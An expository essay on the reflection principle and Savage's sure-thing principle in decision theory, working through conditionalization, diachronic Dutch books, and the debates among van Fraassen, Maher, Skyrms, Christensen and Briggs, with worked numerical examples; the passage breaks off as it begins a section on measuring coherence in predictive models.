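# Reflection and the sure-thing principle as tests of consistency over time

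## What the two principles say and how they are connected

The reflection principle and the sure-thing principle are proposed requirements of rationality that link your present opinions or preferences to those you expect to have later. Under Reflection, if you expect that tomorrow morning you will be 70 percent confident of rain, you should be 70 percent confident tonight. Under the sure-thing principle, if you would choose one option over another whatever the answer to some open question, you should choose it while the question is still open. The statistician Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle an axiom of his decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection in a 1984 article, "Belief and the Will".

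Many people find both principles almost undeniable at first, but many alleged counterexamples to each have been proposed. Someone who violates either principle can often foresee that she will reverse her own judgment, and a clever trading partner can sometimes profit from that. It is much harder to settle whether she is being irrational, partly because each principle's name is used for several claims that are not equivalent.

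### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, treated as a probability. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, lists the rules that credences must obey at any one time: no credence is negative, a necessary truth has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. The credence in A given E, written Cr(A | E), is Cr(A and E) divided by Cr(E), which is the share of the credence in E that falls on cases where A is also true.

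Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning. A person who learns E, and nothing more, should set their credence in A to their old credence in A given E. The things a person might learn usually form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

For example, a patient has credence 10 percent that she has a certain disease, and she takes a test that is positive for 90 percent of people who have it and 20 percent of people who do not. Out of 1,000 patients like her, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. The other 900 are well, and 180 of those test positive. That makes 270 positive results, a third of them from people who are ill. Of the 730 negative results, only 10 are from people who are ill, about 1.4 percent. So if she conditionalizes on her result, her credence will go from 10 percent to either 33.3 percent or 1.4 percent.

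Decisions also depend on utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. Suppose the patient could have a grueling operation. Being well without the operation is worth 100 to her, being well after it 60, being ill after it 50, and being ill without it 0. If her credence that she is ill is 10 percent, the operation has expected utility 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59 and declining has 0.9 × 100 = 90, so she should decline.

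### The forms of Reflection

Write Cr₀ for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. In its original, conditional form, Reflection is the requirement that

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r.$$

According to Reflection, a person's present credence in A should be r on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r. Briggs describes someone who meets this condition as treating her future self as an expert.

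A second form follows by averaging over the later credences she thinks possible:

$$Cr_0(A) = \sum_r r \cdot Cr_0(Cr_1(A) = r).$$

Present credence equals expected later credence. The patient satisfies this because 0.27 × 33.3 percent is about 9 percent and 0.73 × 1.4 percent is about 1 percent, which add up to the 10 percent she started with. She expects the test to change her credence, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower her credence on average.

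The weakest form requires only that present credence lie within the range of possible later credences. For a single proposition, the three forms are not equivalent. A patient who started at 20 percent and foresaw the same two later credences, with the same chances, would have a credence within the range but not equal to the average. Someone who expects to end up at 80 or 20 percent with equal chance, and who is sure that she reads test reports backwards, can have a present credence of 50 percent, which matches the average. But her present credence conditional on ending up at 80 percent is 20 percent, so she breaks the conditional form.

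Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, treated the span form as basic and called it General Reflection, partly because it also covers people with vague opinions, such as someone who thinks rain more likely than not but has no exact probability for it. His argument uses a weather forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news. An outsider studies the forecaster's manual for handling overnight data and finds that the morning forecast will be below 20 percent in every possible scenario. The evening forecast is supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning one, but the forecaster's own procedures guarantee that it is too high. The argument does not rely on betting. Van Fraassen took a violation of the principle as a sign that a person cannot regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her mind.

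The span form is also less weak than it looks, if one applies it to expectations in general as well as to single credences. Van Fraassen recovers the conditional form with a small construction. Define a quantity q that is 0 unless the later credence in A is exactly x. If it is x, let q be 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false. When the later time comes, a person who knows her own credences will expect q to be 0 whatever they are: if her credence in A is x, her expectation is x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0, and otherwise q is simply 0. Every possible later expectation of q is therefore 0, the span has shrunk to a point, and her present expectation must be 0 too. Written out, that present expectation is

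$$Cr_0(A \text{ and } Cr_1(A) = x) - x \cdot Cr_0(Cr_1(A) = x).$$

Setting this to 0 and dividing by the credence that her later credence will be x gives the conditional form.

The expectation form follows at once from conditionalization on a partition, since Cr(A) is the average of the values Cr(A | E) over the members E, weighted by Cr(E). Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that an analyst can gain nothing by merely thinking about data she has not collected, so her expected later opinion must equal her present one. In their example, an analyst compares two hypotheses about a process that yields successes and failures. On the first, the chance of success is exactly one half; on the second, it could be anything between 0 and 1. She starts at even odds and sees five successes in a row, which raises the probability of the second hypothesis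 to 16/19, or about 84 percent. The next trial has about an 80 percent chance of being a success, which would raise that probability to about 90 percent, and about a 20 percent chance of being a failure, which would lower it to about 60 percent. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

Metodiev and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that an agent's beliefs after learning any event follow Bayes' rule, the formula behind conditionalization, and that conditional on every such event, her expected later belief equals the belief the event supports. Then her belief after each possible body of data is also fixed, except on data with probability zero. They acknowledge this exception and that the theorem assumes Bayes' rule. When the data come in separate outcomes of positive probability, the theorem adds little to that assumption, because each outcome is itself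 an event and the assumption already determines her belief after it.

Without such a premise, Reflection does not require conditionalization. A patient who throws the test report away unread and stays at 10 percent whatever happens satisfies every form of Reflection. Van Fraassen accepted this because he did not think rationality requires conditionalizing on evidence. He offered Reflection as a weaker constraint that also applies to people who change their minds in other ways.

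Van Fraassen's argument from conditionalization to Reflection has a gap, which Briggs credits Jonathan Weisberg with finding. The argument conflates the opinions a person might actually reach with those she *thinks* she might reach. If she will in fact conditionalize perfectly but suspects that she won't, her expectation of her later credence can differ from her present credence. Briggs closes the gap with Qualified Reflection, which says that the conditional form holds if the agent is certain that she will conditionalize and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own credences, that her possible evidence forms a partition, and that she can be sure conditionalization is the right rule. Under those conditions, learning that her later credence in A will be r amounts to learning that the true member of the partition is one of those that support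 credence r in A. Her credence in A given that information is an average of the credences those members support, and since each of them is r, the average is r.

For everyone else Briggs supplies a correction term. Distorted Reflection is the equation

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r,$$

where D_r is the amount by which she expects r to overshoot what her evidence will support. Suppose the patient knows that a positive result will frighten her up to 60 percent, when it supports only 33.3. Then D_r is 26.7 percentage points, and her present credence in the disease, given that she will be at 60 percent, should be 33.3 percent. Distorted Reflection is a consequence of the probability rules, so any coherent agent satisfies it. It adds no new demand.

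### The businessman and the horse race

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a piece of property. The businessman believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was going to win, so he decides to buy. In general, the principle says that if one option is at least as good as another given each member of a partition, and better given some member that is possible, then it is better overall. Savage wrote that he knew of no other principle outside logic that people accept so readily.

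The axiom in Savage's formal theory, P2, looks quite different. For Savage, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, much as a bet assigns a payoff to every possible winner of a race. Suppose two acts, f and g, have the same consequence in every state outside some event E. Let f′ and g′ be the acts we get by changing those shared consequences in the same way for both, while leaving the consequences inside E alone. P2 requires that if f is at least as good as g, then f′ is at least as good as g′. In other words, preference between two acts does not depend on their consequences in states where those consequences are the same.

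Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate P2 with four bets on a race between three horses.

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 100 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 100 dollars | 0 |
| f′ | 100 dollars | 0 | 100 dollars |
| g′ | 0 | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |

Here E is the event that A or B wins. If horse C wins, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pair pay 100 dollars. Someone who prefers f to g, presumably because she thinks A is more likely to win than B, must also prefer f′ to g′.

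As Pawitan and Lee observe, the businessman is a poor illustration of P2. P2 involves four acts, but he has only two, and no outcome of the election gives both the same payoff. He notices that buying is better under each outcome, which is dominance across cases, and a person can respect dominance and still violate P2. For example, a bettor who ranks bets by their worst payoff never prefers a bet that pays less in every state. Suppose one bet pays her 100 dollars if A wins, another pays 50 dollars if either A or B wins, and both pay nothing if C wins. The worst payoff of each is 0, so she is indifferent. If 100 dollars on C is added to both bets, their worst payoffs become 0 and 50 dollars, and she strictly prefers the second, although the only change was to a payoff that the two bets share.

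The businessman's reasoning does, however, follow from P2, and the proof uses the missing acts. Under one mixed act, he owns the property if the Republican wins and does not own it if the Democrat wins. In Savage's theory, his preferences rank every assignment of consequences to states, whether or not anyone offers it. Not buying and the mixed act differ only if the Republican wins, and in that case he prefers owning, so he prefers the mixed act to not buying. The mixed act and buying differ only if the Democrat wins, and he prefers owning in that case too, so he prefers buying to the mixed act. Since preferences are transitive, he prefers buying to not buying.

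The same steps work for any finite partition E₁, …, Eₙ. We say that f is at least as good as g given E if f is at least as good as g once both are changed to have the same payoffs outside E. By P2, it does not matter which shared payoffs are used. If f is at least as good as g given each Eᵢ, we can turn g into f by replacing g's payoffs with f's on E₁, then on E₂, and so on. Each replacement changes the act only within one member of the partition, so none makes it worse. After n steps g has become f, so f is at least as good as g, and it is strictly better if any step was a strict improvement. This argument does not cover infinite partitions, because they have no last step.

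### Why a foreseeable reversal needs a culprit

In P2, a preference "given E" is one that a person holds now between acts that differ only inside E. It does not involve learning. Savage told the businessman's story in terms of what the man would do if he *knew* the winner, but he deliberately kept knowledge out of the formal postulate because it would have needed further postulates. Any conclusion about later preferences therefore requires an additional assumption connecting them to P2.

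The updating condition makes this connection by requiring that a person's preferences after learning E be the ones she already held on the supposition that E. For someone who maximizes expected utility with fixed utilities, this condition follows from conditionalization.

Preference reflection is the counterpart of Reflection for choice. It requires you to prefer f to g now if you foresee that you will prefer f to g whatever you learn. It follows from the updating condition and the sure-thing principle. Suppose you are sure that you will learn exactly one member of a finite partition, and that you will prefer f to g whichever one you learn. The updating condition implies that you already prefer f to g given each member, and the sure-thing principle then implies that you prefer f to g outright.

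The derivation can also help diagnose a reversal of preference. Suppose the businessman declines to buy today, knowing that he will want to buy once the result is in, whoever wins. If today he does not favour buying on the supposition of a Republican win, or does not on the supposition of a Democratic win, then his preference after learning that result would differ from his preference when supposing it, and the updating condition fails. If he favours buying on both suppositions and still declines, the sure-thing principle fails. We cannot tell from the reversal alone which of the two has failed. The derivation does not apply if he might forget the result, if he could not tell when he had learned it, or if the property offered after the election is a different bargain from the one offered before.

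A person who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes has neither fault. Her expected utility for an act f splits up along any finite partition:

$$EU(f) = \sum_i Cr(E_i) \cdot EU(f \mid E_i).$$

If she conditionalizes, EU(f | Eᵢ) is the expected utility that f will have for her after she learns Eᵢ. The patient's operation is an example of the averaging.

| What she has learned | Credence that she will learn it | Credence in the disease | Expected utility of operating | Expected utility of declining |
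|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 27% | 33.3% | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| Negative result | 73% | 1.4% | 59.9 | 98.6 |
| Nothing yet | – | 10% | 59 | 90 |

Declining is better by 10 after a positive result and by about 38.8 after a negative one. The weighted average of those two margins is 31, which is its margin now. An average of positive numbers is positive, so an option that is better after every possible result is also better before she learns the result. P2 holds for a similar reason. States in which two acts have the same outcome add the same amount to both sums, so they don't affect the comparison. Both arguments assume that the same weights Cr(Eᵢ) apply to both acts, so they can fail when which act she chooses bears on which member of the partition is true.

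The averaging also explains why the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018), calls the sure-thing principle "essentially a special case" of van Fraassen's span form. In his version, which concerns probabilities, if the probability of A will be α no matter what one learns, it should be α now. That is the span form with a span of zero width. One can extend the remark to preference by applying the span form to the expected margin of f over g. If every expected margin she might later have is positive, her present one lies between positive numbers and so is positive too. For people who maximize expected utility, then, preference reflection is Reflection applied to a difference in utilities.

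The reduction goes no further than that, because P2 also constrains the preferences of people who have no expected utilities, like the timid bettor, and would do so even if they never learned anything. Halpern also shows that the averaging argument works when the agent's possible evidence at any given later time forms a partition. This condition holds if she never forgets and always knows what time it is, but the argument needs repair if she can forget or lose track of time.

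### Plans and the bettors who fail to keep them

Choices made in sequence form a decision tree, which branches where the agent makes a choice and where she learns something. She is diachronically consistent, or what economists usually call dynamically consistent, if the plan she judges best in advance matches the choices she judges best when she gets to them.

Suppose the patient can take a course of pills instead of having the operation. The pills lower her utility by 10 if she is well and leave her at 70 if she is ill. Taking them whatever the test result has expected utility 88, never taking them has 90, and taking them only after a positive result has 94.5. The last plan is best, and she can find it by considering each result separately. Changing what she will do after a positive result does not change her payoffs after a negative one, so by P2 she can ignore those payoffs when she compares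 her options after a positive result. The best plan therefore consists of the best act given each result, and by the updating condition that act will still look best when the result comes. This reasoning also assumes that what she does, or would do, after one result does not affect what she receives after the other. If it does, she can keep both principles and still want to drop her plan.

When a person's later preferences will not match their plan, there are three standard ways to choose, which the story of Ulysses illustrates. He wants to hear the sirens and sail on, but he knows that their song will make him want to steer for the rocks. The plan he thinks best is to stay free, listen, and sail past. A *naive* chooser ignores the coming change of preference, so he stays free, intending to sail past, and wrecks the ship. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the change and knows he would not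 sail past untied, so he compares the remaining options and has the crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser stays free, listens, and sails past as planned, even though he by then prefers to steer for the rocks. In this version of the story, Ulysses violates the updating condition, because his preferences under the song differ from those he now has on the supposition that he hears it.

Inconsistency over time can cost an agent money. A diachronic Dutch book is a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee her a loss. Van Fraassen explains the mechanism with trades instead of bets. A boy values one block at three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. Today he trades three marbles for one block, which he considers fair. In a year he buys three marbles back for nine blocks, which he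 then considers fair. He ends up with the same number of marbles as before and eight fewer blocks. To be safe from such a loss, his present exchange rate has to lie within the range of rates he might have later. The same holds for the price of a bet, and therefore for credences.

The frightened patient, whose credence in the disease will rise to 60 percent after a positive result, faces a version with real bets. It follows Briggs's general recipe for people who do not conditionalize. Before the test, she sells for 33.33 dollars a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she has the disease, with the sale cancelled if the result is negative. If the result is positive, she buys the ticket back at her new fair price of 60 dollars and loses 26.67 dollars. A side bet on the test ensures that she also loses if the result is negative. She collects 19.47 dollars if it is positive and pays 7.20 dollars if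 it is negative, which is fair at her 27 percent credence in a positive result. With both bets, she loses 7.20 dollars whatever the result.

Van Fraassen's first argument for Reflection, in 1984, was a Dutch book argument with the same structure. By 1995 he no longer wanted to base the principle on betting arguments, because they rely on a model of decision that may be too simple, though he still thought them useful as a heuristic. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher object more directly that the bettor will foresee the Dutch book and turn down the first bet, which is an instance of sophisticated choice. Briggs reports this objection but finds Brian Skyrms's reply to them compelling.

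## The bookmaker and the drug: when you do not trust your later beliefs

The following example, which Maher (1992) used in *Diachronic Rationality* with less extreme numbers, shows how van Fraassen's Dutch book for Reflection works. A driver on her way to a party thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will have ten drinks tonight. Let A be the claim that she can drive safely after ten drinks, and suppose that a session in a driving simulator will eventually settle it. Her credence in A is 0.1 and will stay there if she does not have the drinks. She knows that having them would raise it to 0.9 through the effect of alcohol alone. So her present credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence will be 0.9, is still 0.1, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

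Briggs writes r for the later credence in A, d for the present credence that the later one will be r, and n for the present credence in A given that it will be. For the driver, r = 0.9, d = 0.5 and n = 0.1. A bookmaker offers her three bets, each at a price she considers fair at the time.

Bet 1 comes before the party. For n = 10 cents, she sells him a ticket that pays 1 dollar if A is true. The sale is off unless her later credence is 0.9.

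She also makes Bet 2 before the party. She receives (1 − d)(r − n) = 40 cents if her later credence is 0.9 and pays d(r − n) = 40 cents if it is not. The bet is fair because she is 50 percent confident that her later credence will be 0.9.

Bet 3 takes place during the party, and only if her credence has reached 0.9. She pays r = 90 cents for a ticket that is worth 1 dollar if A is true.

| Driver's gain or loss | Later credence 0.9, A true | Later credence 0.9, A false | Later credence stays at 0.1 |
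|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$0.90 | +$0.10 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Bet 3 | +$0.10 | −$0.90 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

If she drinks, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out, but she sold one for 10 cents and bought the other for 90. She wins back half of the difference on Bet 2. If she stays sober, she just loses Bet 2. In general the loss is d(r − n), and when r is smaller than n the bookmaker takes the opposite side of every bet.

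The philosopher David Lewis devised the book against people who do not conditionalize, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It uses the same three bets, except that "she learns E" replaces "her later credence is r", n becomes her credence in A given E, and r becomes the credence she moves to after learning E. The frightened patient lost 7.20 dollars to this book. It also requires that her possible evidence form a partition and that she cannot be mistaken about which member she has learned.

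Because the two books are so alike, an objection to one also threatens the other. If Reflection is not a requirement of rationality, a guaranteed loss across time does not prove irrationality, and conditionalization loses one of its best-known defences. But the two books apply to different people. The patient actually moves to the wrong credence when the result is positive, whereas the driver may stay sober and conditionalize perfectly all her life and still lose 40 cents, because she thought she might fail to do so.

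### A drug and a magician

In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) discusses LSQ, an imaginary drug that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you are certain that you will take LSQ before tomorrow. Under Reflection, you should be 99 percent confident now that you can fly, because you know you will be tomorrow. But your going to take the drug is no evidence that you can fly.

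One might defend Reflection by denying that the drugged person is still you. Maher calls this a desperate move. Hardly anyone believes that a person stops existing after ten drinks, and the defence works only if you are certain that you would.

He also argues that if Reflection were a requirement, rational people would sometimes have to take mind-altering drugs. Suppose a bookmaker lets you call a coin toss, and you win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong. You think heads and tails are equally likely, so you decline. Someone then offers you a free, harmless pill that will make you certain of heads or certain of tails, and you think each effect is equally likely. If you satisfy Reflection, you now believe the coin will land whichever way the pill makes you certain it will. You therefore expect to win $1 by taking the pill, and if you maximize expected utility, you must take it.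 In fact, taking the pill amounts to calling the toss at random, which has an expected value of minus 50 cents.

Maher's magician, Persi, is a subtler case than the pill. You are 90 percent confident that Persi knows how a coin toss will come out, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Reflection requires your credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, to be 1. That is too high, since Persi may not know the outcome. But you should not ignore him, because he, unlike the pill, will probably lead you to a true belief.

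Briggs's Qualified Reflection applies only if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that your evidence will be true. In both cases, you fail at least one of these conditions. If LSQ simply raises your confidence above what your evidence supports, you cannot be certain that you will conditionalize. If it makes you hallucinate a good reason to think you can fly, you cannot be certain that your evidence will be true. With Persi, you expect to treat good testimony as conclusive, which is a failure to conditionalize. You also fail the first condition if you expect to forget something.

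Nearly everyone has some doubt on one of these points and so needs Distorted Reflection, which subtracts the expected overshoot. In Persi's case the sum is easy. There is a 50 percent chance that he will report heads, and if he does you will become certain of heads. Given that report, there is a 90 percent chance that he knew, a 5 percent chance that he guessed and was right, and a 5 percent chance that he guessed and was wrong. The report therefore supports a credence of 0.95, and you expect to overshoot by D₁ = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95. (Maher gives 0.9, which leaves out the lucky guesses.)

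Briggs checks this answer against a version in which Persi talks faster when he is guessing. There is then a 45 percent chance of a slow report of heads, which justifies certainty, and a 5 percent chance of a quick one, which supports only 0.5. The expected overshoot is

$$D_1 = \frac{0.45 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.05,$$

which again gives 0.95. A small error every time he reports heads and a large error one time in ten call for the same correction.

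For LSQ, the answer depends on whether anything could justify the belief that you can fly. If nothing could, learning that you will believe it should not change your credence. Briggs also considers a version in which God might descend from the clouds and announce that you can fly. Suppose you give this a chance of 1 in 1,000, and your credence that you can fly is 99 percent if it happens and 0.1 percent if it doesn't. If there is also a 50 percent chance that you will take LSQ, learning that you will be 99 percent confident should raise your credence to only about 0.3 percent, because the drug is by far the more likely cause. If the chance of taking LSQ is also 1 in 1,000, your credence should rise to about 50 percent.

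Briggs thinks Reflection gives the right answer in one of its alleged counterexamples. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that within three months most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason. If she expects to end up doubtful herself, and trusts both the evidence she will get and her response to it, she should be doubtful now. Many people would object that expecting contrary evidence is different from having it, but the track record of other small-town scientists is evidence she already has. Reflection rules out remaining confident while predicting her own justified doubt, though it does not tell her how much weight to give that record.

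Maher doubts that any restricted version of Reflection can be both true and informative. If it covers only changes with certain causes, say testimony but not drugs, a smooth-talking Persi who knows nothing about the coin is a counterexample. If it covers only changes that a person regards as learning, nobody can violate it, because in Maher's view to regard a change as learning just *is* to satisfy Reflection with respect to it. Qualified Reflection avoids the first problem because its conditions do not mention causes. It comes close to the second, since it requires nothing further of a person who already obeys the probability rules and meets its conditions.

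### Seeing the book coming

None of this explains what is wrong with the Dutch book. The driver seems reasonable, but according to the table she will lose 40 cents.

Maher, who credits the point to Levi, replies that she will refuse to play. Before the party she can see that if she accepts the first two bets and gets drunk, she will also buy the 90-cent ticket. Accepting is therefore worth minus 40 cents, and refusing is worth nothing. The early bets are fair on their own, but the drunken purchase works like a tax on them. Someone who thinks rain is 50 percent likely can sensibly refuse an even-money bet on rain if she has to pay tax on her winnings and cannot deduct her losses. If she isn't sure that the bookmaker will offer the late ticket, she might accept early bets on slightly favourable terms, but then she is taking a risk for a possible gain, as people often do.

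*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) replies that Maher has the bookmaker go home once she refuses the early bets, when he could still sell her the ticket for 90 cents if she gets drunk. By her sober credences the ticket is worth 10 cents, so buying it costs her 80 cents on average, and there is a 50 percent chance that she will buy it. Refusing the early bets is therefore worth minus 40 cents, the same as accepting them. If the bookmaker pays her a tiny premium on each trade, accepting is strictly better, because it involves more trades. She therefore accepts even though she foresees the Dutch book. The bookmaker also has a reason to return as he says he will, because if he shares her sober credences, he expects to make 80 cents on the late ticket.

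Skyrms proved his result for a person with a publicly known rule for updating on a particular observation. Conditionalization is the only rule that protects her, and she does strictly better by choosing it if she can choose her rule in advance. The same arithmetic applies to the driver, but the advice to choose conditionalization does not help her, because once she is drunk she will not be following a rule she chose. Her best protection is to leave her wallet with a friend, which is a form of sophisticated choice.

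She could also become coherent by raising her present conditional credence to 0.9 to match her drunken opinion. Skyrms rejects that sort of remedy and agrees with Maher that rationality does not always require coherence. His proof does not imply that Ulysses should become certain, before he sails, that he will be safe if he hears the sirens.

A different objection is that the bookmaker may not know enough to carry out the plan. The driver is certain to lose only if he cannot misread her. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that the bookmaker has to find out during the party whether her credence is 0.9. If she is drunk but he thinks she is sober, he does not offer the late ticket. She then collects 40 cents on Bet 2 and, if A is false, keeps the 10 cents from Bet 1, ending up 50 cents ahead.

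Rescorla also denies that people always know their own credences, so a bookmaker who knows everything a person knows may still not know that person's credences. A defence attorney who thinks his client is almost certainly guilty may have convinced himself that he has doubts, and nobody can tell a credence of exactly 0.9 from one that differs in the fourteenth decimal place. Rescorla argues that if people can be wrong about their own credences, a person who obeys the probability rules and conditionalizes but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, whereas a person who follows some other updating rule still does. The difference arises because the bookmaker needs to know only the frightened patient's updating rule and test result to exploit her, and he can check the result without knowing her credences.

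Rescorla is right that the loss is not logically guaranteed, but this should not reassure the driver much. If the bookmaker overlooks her drunkenness one time in twenty, her expected loss by her own sober credences falls only from 40 cents to 38.

### Is she irrational or only unlucky?

Christensen accepts that the driver loses money but denies that this makes her irrational. He compares her to two people who share a bank account. Suppose one of them has credence 0.1 in a claim and the other has 0.9. A bookmaker can buy a 1-dollar ticket on the claim from the first for 10 cents and sell it to the second for 90, and the account will be 80 cents poorer whatever happens. Neither person is irrational; they lose money because they disagree and share an account. Christensen thinks the driver's sober and drunken selves are in the same position, since holding one belief on Monday and its opposite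 on Tuesday is no more a contradiction than two people holding opposite beliefs.

Briggs objects that this would also excuse a person who changes her credences at whim, since every change of mind is a disagreement between an earlier and a later self. People can't draw inferences or make plans over time unless their earlier and later selves cohere better than two strangers do. A requirement of coherence over time must still let people change their minds, but it should rule out changes that make no sense by their present standards. Briggs thinks that conditionalization does both.

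Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt in order to defend conditionalization without defending Reflection. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who believes that she holds contradictory beliefs is self-doubting. That belief may well be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

Briggs's test for bets works in the same way. We hold fixed the bets that a person's actual credences lead her to accept, and check how they turn out in every possible world, including those in which she has different credences. The bets reveal incoherence if they lose money in all of those worlds, but only self-doubt if they make money in some.

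If the driver stays sober, she holds only Bets 1 and 2 and loses 40 cents. But the same two bets would make her 50 cents if she got drunk and A were false. Rescorla gets the same outcome by letting the bookmaker make a mistake. So by Briggs's test the sober driver is only self-doubting. If she does get drunk and buys the late ticket, she holds all three bets, which together lose between 30 cents and 1.30 dollars in every world. She is then incoherent, but she has also failed to conditionalize. This seems right, because predicting that you will lose your judgment is different from losing it, and it would be a mistake not to predict it when you have good evidence that it will happen.

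Anna Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the Dutch book test for coherence is too strict and wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, she proposes that a set of bets proves incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved, much as a logical contradiction is false however one interprets its non-logical words. The Dutch books for the probability rules meet this condition, but the one for Reflection does not. Mahtani leaves open whether any Dutch book for conditionalization meets it. Rescorla rejects the proposal because people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. If "her later credence is 0.9" meant something else, a bet on it would be a different bet.

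Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock treat Reflection as a description of an idealized agent. Their "Rational Joe" sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he corrects the errors he notices and has no reason to expect to err more in one direction than the other, so his expected later credence is the right one. On this account the driver need not imitate Joe, because she knows that alcohol would bias her in a particular direction. Briggs compares people who imitate Joe without his virtues to people who never apologize because angels don't need to.

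Even so, Briggs finds the account unsatisfying, partly because it does not explain where the Dutch book goes wrong. The driver also doesn't need to have a fault that Joe lacks, only to suspect that she might. And Joe's balance of errors gives him only the expectation form of Reflection, because the conditional form requires the errors to cancel at each possible later credence. Errors can balance overall without balancing at every value, since someone who ends up certain of a hard scientific hypothesis is more likely to have overestimated the evidence than someone who ends up at 45 percent.

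In his 1984 defence of Reflection, van Fraassen appealed to commitment as well as to betting losses. He held that to judge something probable is to make a kind of commitment, and that a person of integrity stands behind her commitments, including future ones. If I told you that I might promise to marry you and then not do it, I would undermine my own promises. He thought a person does something similar if she says that, supposing she will have credence r in A tomorrow, her credence in A now is not r.

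Maher agrees that a credence is a commitment, but only to choosing in a certain way now. When the driver is drunk, she will act on the credences she has then, so she is not predicting that she will break a commitment. She is saying that those later credences would be foolish, which is more like saying that it would be a mistake to promise to marry you. A person can say that without losing her integrity. Van Fraassen's comparison fits someone who announces a considered opinion while predicting that she will drop it for no reason, but not someone who expects to be drugged.

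The physicists Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack read Reflection more modestly. They treat a violation as a sign that a person's credences are incoherent, but not as a guide to which one she should change. On this reading the LSQ case is no longer absurd, because nobody has to conclude that she can fly. The driver might remove the conflict by arranging not to drink, which would reduce d to 0 without changing her low opinion of drunk driving. But if she cannot avoid drinking, her doubts about her drunken judgment and her prediction that she will be drunk are both well supported, and any change that made her coherent would leave her believing something her evidence does not support.

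### Requirements on a single moment

If earlier and later selves are like two people, perhaps rationality constrains only what a person believes and prefers at any one time, with no separate requirements linking one time to another. Defenders of this view call it time-slice rationality.

The view does not rule out Reflection, which relates the driver's present credence in A to her present opinions about her later credence, and so is already a requirement on one moment. Conditionalization is more vulnerable, at least if it is a rule about what a person must do once the evidence is in. Skyrms suggests a way to save much of it. His Dutch book applies to a strategy, which consists of today's prices for bets and a function from possible observations to revised prices. He thinks scepticism like Christensen's comes from looking at two sets of credences held on different days. A person has the whole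 strategy today, so someone who rejects all requirements across time can still agree that it is a mistake to plan today to update in any way other than conditionalization.

A time-slice theorist cannot call a person irrational for departing from her plan to conditionalize. Often the theorist can criticize the later credence directly. The drunken driver's 0.9 does not fit her evidence at the time, which includes everything she knows about alcohol. The case is harder when the evidence permits several opinions. Suppose a juror could reasonably be either 40 or 60 percent confident that the defendant is guilty, and she drifts from one to the other overnight without learning anything. If each opinion is reasonable when she holds it, a time-slice theorist has nothing to criticize. Briggs would object that the change makes no sense by the juror's earlier standards, and a bookmaker who saw it coming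 could profit from it. Whether one thinks the juror has done something wrong is probably the best test of which view one holds.

Maher's positive proposal also concerns a single moment, the moment of choice. He thinks that violating Reflection is not irrational, but that *choosing* a change in your credences that violates it often is. He proves a theorem about two acts, only the first of which might lead to such a change. The theorem assumes that the acts affect your utility only through your later choices, that the second act would teach you anything the first would, and that neither act influences the relevant facts or is evidence about them except through its effects. Under these assumptions, the second act has at least as high an expected utility as the first. This explains why you should refuse the coin-toss pill.

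It also explains the exceptions. If you refuse to talk to Persi, you avoid becoming overconfident, but you also miss what he could have told you. With the same bet on the toss, talking to him is worth 70 cents by Maher's figure of 0.9, or 85 cents if you count the lucky guesses. Or if a superior being gave eternal bliss to everyone who was certain that pigs can fly, you would have good reason to take a drug that made you certain of it. In both cases you rationally choose to become someone who does not conditionalize, so on Maher's account conditionalization isn't a universal requirement either. A defender of conditionalization could reply that you can have good practical reasons to acquire a credence that is an irrational response to your evidence. Maher's argument does not separate the practical assessment of a credence from the evidential one.

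### How much a bookmaker can take

The driver lost 40 cents on tickets that paid a dollar, and she would have lost more on larger tickets. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest share of a bettor's wealth that a bookmaker can be sure of taking. The bettor in the paper is a statistical model that predicts, takes in new data and predicts again. The paper calls the model coherent if its predictions satisfy the expectation form of Reflection.

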